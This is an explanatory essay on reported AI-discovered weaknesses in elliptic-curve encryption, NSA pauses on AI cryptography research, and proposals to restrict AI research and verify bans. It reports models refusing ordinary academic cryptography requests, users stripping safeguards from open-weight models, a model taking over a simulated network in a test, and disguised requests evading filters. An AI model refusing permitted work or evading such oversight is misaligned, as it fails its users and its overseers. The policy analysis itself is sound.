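The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to their public and internal models to prevent them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than intended.

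### How urgent the problem is

The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" in its own notice, but agreed with the other agencies in the joint statement that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised most users to take "a measured approach". Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company had received a briefing and that the matter was serious. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the notices.

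These positions conflict less than they seem to. Replacing encryption takes years, so an organisation may need to start now even if nobody can exploit the weakness yet. Some devices have encryption built into hardware that their owners cannot update, and equipment bought now may stay in service for a long time. Adversaries are also recording encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, and moving to a new standard protects only the messages sent after the move.

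The mixed tone still did harm. Bitcoin, which depends on digital signatures, fell sharply. By the end of the week, an unnamed US official was assuring reporters that "the world is not ending". The security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that panic could push organisations into a rushed upgrade that costs more than a planned one and takes down important systems.

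Press reports differ on the government's deadline. Otto writes that federal agencies must finish the change by 2030. Matishak and Martin report that President Trump's June order allows until 2035, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems.

### What is known about the affected algorithms

The government and the companies have not named any algorithm. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) summarises the best public account, a New York Times report that cites unnamed sources. The sources said the weakness affects a "weaker version" of elliptic-curve cryptography and that an attacker would not need a quantum computer. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web browsing, messaging, banking apps and cryptocurrency wallets. It does the same work as older public-key methods with much shorter keys, by using arithmetic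 on the points of a curve.

Other clues suggest the same thing. The NSA's guidance tells operators of national security systems to remove several unapproved methods, without calling any of them broken. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the choice of methods that someone may have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, much as Soviet readers had learned from a deletion in the Smyth Report. Bruce Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256, a common 256-bit curve, was broken.

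Cryptographers can call a system "broken" even when the attack on it is too slow to use. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack a million times faster would still take about 2¹⁰⁸ steps, which no one could carry out, but many cryptographers would call the curve broken. Schneier's source and the official reassurances could therefore both be right.

It is less clear whether the discoveries affect RSA, the other main public-key method. Prince advised people to assume that they do. But the NSA suggested RSA with 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change. Its guidance is for American military and classified systems, so the agency has little reason to recommend anything it considers weak.

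### Whether OpenAI rediscovered the weakness

How long the secret can last depends partly on whether OpenAI found the weakness independently, and the sources conflict on this. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had "separately" found weaknesses, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) paraphrases this as discovering them independently. But according to the New York Times's sources, Anthropic had known of the elliptic-curve weakness since at least October and OpenAI managed to replicate it in November, and "replicate" usually means reproducing a result that somebody else has already reported. The joint statement also leaves open whether both companies found the same weakness.

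If OpenAI had heard nothing about the weakness, a second laboratory may have needed only about a month to find it, and others with similar models could soon do the same. If Anthropic or the government had given OpenAI the method, its success confirms the result but doesn't show how quickly someone without that help would find it. The two accounts would be consistent if OpenAI had learned only that a weakness existed and then used its own models to find it. That seems the most likely explanation, but nobody has confirmed it.

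It would also be the most worrying explanation, because foreign laboratories now have a similar hint. They know that AI models can find such a weakness and, if press reports are right, roughly where to look. Clifford Cocks of GCHQ found a method of public-key encryption in an evening after hearing the idea.

Even an independent discovery after one month would not show how long others will take. If discoveries happen at a constant rate, a single one-month wait is consistent with an average wait of anywhere from about eight days to just over three years.

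### The pauses and the proposed rules

*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes the series of leaks that made the restrictions on research public. The Information first reported that OpenAI had kept its models away from code-breaking mathematics. Next came a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had each received an NSA request to suspend such work. On 4 December the Financial Times added that the agency wanted any further work confined to small teams cooperating with it.

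Reuters published the fullest account on 6 December, based on two unnamed sources, and Geo News carried it as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). According to the report, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's research had been on hold since October, and Google had effectively stopped in November. The NSA had also sent the companies proposed rules for the future.

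- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings from AI code-breaking.
- Companies would limit how far commercial users could search for weaknesses in encryption algorithms.

The government often requires clearances for private employees who work on its secret projects, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions or have to leave the work to American colleagues. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own results if the government classified them.

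Commercial users already face limits. Grubbs (2026) reports in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that models have begun refusing ordinary research requests from academic cryptographers, including some they would have helped with a few weeks earlier. Anthropic announced further restrictions while he was writing. A filter that blocks work on attacks will also block some defensive research, because designers test a new cipher by trying to break it.

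### The legal authority

Nobody has publicly identified a law that lets the NSA impose these rules. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) describes the agency's authority as unclear. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, or which agency would enforce them. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, appealed instead to the companies' commitments to act responsibly under what he called the "historic White House Accord".

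The existing powers fit the case poorly. A secrecy order requires a patent application, the born secret rule covers only nuclear information, and ordinary classification applies to private research only if the government owns, commissions or controls it. Export rules are probably the closest fit, but the Commerce Department enforces them, and the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s never settled whether the First Amendment allows such restrictions.

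The NSA may not need a law as long as the companies agree, because a company can stop its own research and restrict its own models whenever it likes. A request is also harder to challenge in court than an order. In the 1980s the agency had to persuade researchers one by one to send in their papers, but it can now affect research around the world by persuading three companies.

### Support and objections

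In a podcast released on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". This is a good argument for leaving the decision to public officials rather than competing companies, but it does not settle whether those officials should work for a code-breaking agency.

The NSA denied that it was "slowing down advances in technology". It said it was working with the laboratories to defend against the threat while advancing research that helps national security.

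Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument with approval and announced tighter limits on their models. Both companies presumably accept the limits but would like to resume their own research.

Soghoian put the objection more bluntly to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He expects foreign companies to carry out the research that Americans cannot. He is probably right over several years, but a delay of a few months can still help defenders if they use it. The pause also uses up some of the American lead. One of Reuters' sources said it has set Anthropic back nearly two months, and by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind.

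Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, believes restrictions would leave the public and the government more exposed. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026) cites two cases as reasons to distrust official control. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device whose keys the government would hold, and the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it. Later the NSA secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating keys. NIST withdrew the standard after Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013.

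Soghoian, who sits on the board of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, writes that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy. Those who talk risk losing access to the most important event in their field. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them explain the findings in public, and he wants NIST, rather than the NSA, to speak for the government. Paul Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, fears that the NSA "could win the next Crypto War without firing a shot", though he accepts that the safety concerns are legitimate.

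### The defenders' head start and the NSA's interest

Keeping the attack itself secret does little harm to defenders. The DNA companies had to see the redesigned toxins before they could repair their screening software, but a bank can switch to the existing post-quantum standards without knowing how its old encryption fails. It does need to know which systems to replace first and how soon, and the official notices are vaguest on these points. Keeping the algorithm's name secret may have been reasonable in October, but now that newspapers have printed it, official silence mainly hurts people who do not know whom to believe.

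The head start can protect organisations that move quickly, but probably not those that wait for the federal deadlines. If rivals would take a year on average to find the weakness, counting from early December, there is about a 56% chance that it stays secret until the end of June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI plan to have moved. The chance that it stays secret until the end of 2030 is about 2%. If rivals take only three months on average, the chance that it stays secret until the end of June 2027 falls to about 10%.

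The NSA has a conflict of interest because a weakness that endangers American banks may also let it read foreign messages. Its decision to urge a faster move is good evidence that it is putting defence first here, since foreign governments can read the notice too. But outsiders cannot tell whether it already knew of the weakness, or how long it would have stayed silent if two companies had not found it.

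A first look at future findings would worsen this conflict. The government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying, but Soghoian considers the process biased towards secrecy. The result could resemble the differential cryptanalysis case, in which the NSA's silence left users of weaker ciphers exposed for years. A rule that gave NIST the findings at the same time and set a deadline for warning the public would keep most of the defenders' head start without letting the code-breakers decide alone whether to disclose a flaw.

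Stopping the research is harder to justify than withholding an attack that someone has already found. The government is telling everyone to move quickly to the lattice standards, which are newer and less tested than the methods they replace. HAWK failed before anyone depended on it because Anthropic was free to attack it. If ML-KEM has a serious flaw, it is best to find it before the rest of the internet has switched.

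## Proposals to restrict AI research itself

The NSA's proposed rules would limit what AI companies do with their models in one field, cryptography. Other proposals would restrict research that makes models more capable in every field. Here the blueprint is a method for building an AI system, which might itself invent blueprints for weapons, cyberattacks or better AI systems.

Governments can try to restrict the training method, the weights that training produces, the chips that do the computing, or the use of the finished system.

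| Target | Form | Ease of copying | Main controls in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Ideas, papers and source code | One person can explain a method to another | Company secrecy and employment contracts |
| Model weights | A large computer file | Anyone who has the file can copy it | Company security, and US export orders on particular models |
| AI chips | Manufactured goods | Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones | Export licences |
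| Use of the system | Usually an online service | Rivals can train a model on its answers | The developer's filters and terms of service |

Even the largest models are easy to carry. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fit on an external hard drive.

### GPT-2 and the first controls on weights

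OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, in February 2019 but released only a small version. The company worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It released larger versions in May and August while it watched for misuse, and published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students at Brown University trained and published their own version of the full model in August, at an estimated cost of $50,000. OpenAI had described its method in a paper, so others could repeat the training without the original weights.

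The US government first restricted exports of AI model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Companies would need a licence to send abroad the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The rule exempted open-weight models and made exceptions for companies from close allies. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department under President Trump announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It argued that the rule would stifle American innovation and had damaged relations with the countries it placed in a second tier.

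The department used export law again in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a directive that required Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The 2025 rule had covered only the transfer of weights, but the directive also affected customers who only used the models over the internet.

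The US Congress has not passed a general law on releasing AI models, so the government uses export orders for particular models and otherwise relies on agreements with developers. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models whether or not their weights are public. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that the voluntary code of practice under the Act concentrates on checks before release, because developers can hardly monitor an open-weight model afterwards. Neither American nor European law requires AI training methods to be kept secret.

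### A law to classify AI methods

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how the United States could restrict the publication of AI research. Congress would authorise an agency to classify sensitive AI research, including work by companies and universities. Researchers could publish only what the government had cleared, and publishing anything else would carry penalties like those for leaking other classified information. The scheme is modelled on the Atomic Energy Act and its "born secret" rule.

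American courts would probably treat methods and weights differently. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects training algorithms, because programmers write them as text that other people read and discuss. Weights likely have no such protection, because they instruct a machine and nobody discusses trillions of them one by one. The Third Circuit's later ruling on gun files supports this distinction. This complicates a classification scheme, because the methods it is meant to keep secret have the stronger claim to First Amendment protection.

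Stopping a researcher from publishing a method would be a prior restraint, which the government could justify only by showing that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In the *Progressive* case, the government could point to the known power of nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated such destructive power, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint over speculative risks, even existential ones. The encryption weaknesses of 2026 give the government better evidence, but they would support an order against publishing a particular attack much more strongly than an order against publishing a better way to train models, since the harm from a training method depends on what someone later builds with it.

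The government would also need a new law. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political significance, and no agency has such authority over AI research. Even with a new law, ordinary procedure would slow the agency down. For example, Mark and Scher list steps adding up to 268 days that it would have to complete before it could ask ten or more companies a standard set of questions. They want Congress to waive such requirements.

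Mark and Scher would rely on intelligence agencies to find breaches, and admit that enforcement would be hard. AI researchers can share results and start developing a system from a personal computer. Secrets also leak from organisations that vet everyone. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a member of the Air National Guard, was arrested over top secret documents that had circulated on the chat service Discord.

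### A draft treaty that bans research

An American law would not bind researchers elsewhere. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, could cause human extinction. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

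The draft prohibits any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². The upper limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. The draft also restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train,
- methods for training outside monitored sites or evading the limits on computing,
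- advances in manufacturing AI chips, and
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal. An international technical body would sort restricted research into work that it monitors and work that is prohibited. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

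Scher and colleagues acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limits on computing would fail without such a ban. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Sixteen of these powerful Nvidia chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running at half their maximum speed, would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for three years, the same 16 chips could produce an equally capable model in about eight weeks.

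Each country would set its own penalties and enforce the ban at home. To find breaches, the United States and China would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get protection from retaliation and an offer of asylum. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

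These inspections have a serious gap because the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. Every inspection needs the agreement of all members of an executive council, and these two countries would be its first members. The draft lets both gather intelligence independently, which would be their main protection against each other.

Scher and colleagues concede that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty, and that it would mean giving up useful AI and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but not necessarily a few researchers working on a different approach to AI with ordinary hardware.

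### Whether inspectors could find banned research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines that problem in detail, using the draft treaty as its example. It leaves open exactly which research to ban and lists 28 measures that could help an international inspection body. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work seem most useful against secret projects. For known AI companies, Scher prefers automated checks, such as an AI system that reads a company's code and reports only signs of banned work, because human inspectors would then see fewer trade secrets.

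The hardest problem is a data centre that inspectors don't know about, even a small one. About half of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. The draft treaty would leave clusters up to twice that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster that small.

Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually need more chips to test its ideas and still more to train a powerful model. The largest clusters would be monitored, and Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on them and look for undeclared methods. A secret group could still make discoveries, but it would have trouble using them at scale. Code review seems the most promising of the technical measures because it doesn't require inspectors to find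 the group. It fails against a government with a large secret data centre.

A ban might work even if inspectors missed many violations, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses that effort on advanced AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, the threefold gain in efficiency that now takes a year would take between 10 and 100 years. Progress would probably slow less than that, since the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas and get help from AI systems.

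### Keeping chips and weights from terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes narrower restrictions. Its non-proliferation plan would keep chips, model weights and research ideas away from terrorists and small hostile states, but would not stop leading countries from doing AI research. Between great powers, it relies on deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI.

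Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that names the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, with help from cameras that reveal tampering. The chips could also estimate their location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country. A missing chip would indicate a breach, and penalties would include fines, criminal charges and a ban on further purchases.

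Companies would protect model weights and research ideas by limiting which employees had access and watching for insiders who might leak them. The plan also includes an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist, which is much narrower than a ban on all open-weight models. To apply it, governments would have to agree on a test of virology skill that showed what a model could do after someone had removed its safeguards.

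Hendrycks and colleagues admit that companies cannot realistically keep secrets from a superpower. Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies, and many of their colleagues would also have trouble passing government vetting. If the companies dismissed all these people, they would take their skills abroad. Their plan is therefore meant only to stop terrorists and insiders who would leak for ideological reasons. They also assume that satellites can easily find secret data centres, which is plausible for the enormous ones that train leading models but not for something as small as Scher's eight chips.

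### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

The draft treaty and *Superintelligence Strategy* both borrow from nuclear arms control. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that nuclear technology is a poor model for three reasons. AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important use of nuclear fission is in weapons. AI needs no input as scarce as plutonium or enriched uranium. And a country gains a great deal from its first nuclear weapon, even a crude one, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

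Supporters of controls point out that governments can count chips, which they cannot do with training methods. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. It depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the memory that AI chips need. Leading developers also use thousands of chips at a time, which draw a lot of power and are hard to hide.

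AI Frontiers replies that smugglers have moved many advanced chips to China despite export controls, and that Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own. Export controls would then delay the spread of AI but not stop it. Even a perfect count of chips would become less useful each year, because the number needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, whereas physics sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb. Counting chips is therefore a good way to control the largest training runs for some years, but not what people can do with methods they already know.

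*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it provides concepts for analysing rivalry, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and offers warnings. Finding that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. This is a good defence of studying the history, but it doesn't rebut AI Frontiers, which objects to copying the policies.

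One warning is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to one account in Hatz's review, it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. On this reading, China is unlikely to accept AI limits that freeze an American lead. The draft treaty partly avoids this problem by giving the United States and China each a veto and stopping both from advancing, though other countries would have less say.

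### Staff, copied answers and open-weight models

Chip controls also leave several ways for knowledge to spread. Researchers who change jobs take methods and tacit knowledge with them, and the centrifuge designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan took to Pakistan show how much one employee can carry. Governments may at least be able to track the most important technical staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and they cite an Amazon executive who would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to build a leading model.

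Tracking so few people is feasible, but it could make their work less attractive and push some to move abroad. Scher and colleagues suggest paying them as well. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work.

Rivals can also copy a model by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. In March 2023 a team at Stanford University trained a small Meta model on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had generated. The project cost less than $600, and the small model behaved much like OpenAI's in the team's first tests. Copies made this way are usually weaker than the original, but making them requires neither its weights nor its training method. Developers can look for customers who collect answers in bulk. They can also avoid the problem by keeping a model internal, but then nobody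 outside the company benefits from it.

Open-weight models make such copying unnecessary. Developers cannot recall them, and users can cheaply remove their safeguards through further training. Licence terms offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, a use their licence prohibited.

The most capable models have mostly been closed, so controls have some value. In a joint British and American test in July 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski report, Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. The gap was narrowing, so withholding a closed model's weights may delay access to its abilities by only months. Restricting a country's own developers also does not stop foreign companies from publishing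 models. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

Özcan and colleagues suggest deciding separately how openly to release each model. Developers would publish weights only after showing that they could manage the risks, and would share more dangerous models with fewer people. This makes more sense than a general rule for or against openness, because the most popular open-weight models differ in size by a factor of about 400. But the approach depends on developers in every country accepting similar standards, and in 2025 a company could freely publish a model that another company would have considered too dangerous to release.

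### Concentrated power and outside safety research

Restrictions also give power to whoever keeps access. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind leading AI, and the withdrawal of Anthropic's models showed other countries how quickly they could lose access to such AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a worse danger. Rivals might attack first if they believed, even wrongly, that the United States alone was about to get AI powerful enough to threaten their survival.

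Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help an authoritarian government, since it would require states to monitor data centres and researchers. But they argue that the present course is more dangerous, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave between one and ten people in control of it. This argument supports a halt that denies the technology to everyone more strongly than it supports a classification scheme, which would leave the technology with the government and a few approved companies.

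Restrictions would also hinder safety research. Outside scientists can study an open-weight model directly, modify it and repeat each other's experiments. If governments restrict weights and methods, the public will depend more on companies to find faults in their own products. Developers could give approved outsiders supervised access, much as IBBIS does with the withheld data on redesigned toxins, but the developers or the government would then choose their own critics.

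Under the draft treaty, developers working above 10²² operations could use only training techniques on an approved list, so a new method for making models safer would need permission before anyone could test it at that scale. Yet Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for ending the halt should be years of success in solving safety problems. Officials would therefore have to review safety work quickly and recognise methods that also make models more capable.

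### When AI systems do the research

Most of these controls assume that people do the research. Researchers need salaries and colleagues, they may fear prison, and some will report a secret project. AI systems have none of these needs or fears, and anyone who has the weights can run as many copies as their chips allow. Scher concludes that most secret AI projects need both human experts and chips until AI systems become capable enough at this research, and only chips after that. Interviews and job records would then reveal little about a project with few human employees.

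The draft treaty concentrates on stopping new training because, in August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up work on superintelligence substantially. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading companies, so governments would also have to monitor how people use existing models. This is harder because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

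Automation makes some inspections easier. Reading everything a researcher writes would be an extreme invasion of privacy, but recording and checking an AI system's work raises fewer objections. Companies already use automated filters to detect other kinds of misuse and could extend them to banned research. However, users might disguise their requests, and the filters work only on chips that inspectors can monitor.

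Scher also considers preventing such AI systems from existing. A treaty might limit computer code to 5 per cent of a model's training data, or require chips that run only approved models. Limiting code would make AI much worse at programming, one of its most valuable uses. Approving models would require a reliable test to show that they cannot do the research, and no such test exists. Neither measure would help with capable models whose weights are already public, unless governments controlled the chips that run them.

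Secrecy about methods also becomes less effective. Software developers have found that different groups using language models report the same security flaws within days of each other. Groups that ask similar models how to make training cheaper might likewise arrive at the same method, without leaks, stolen files or former employees from the laboratory that found it first.
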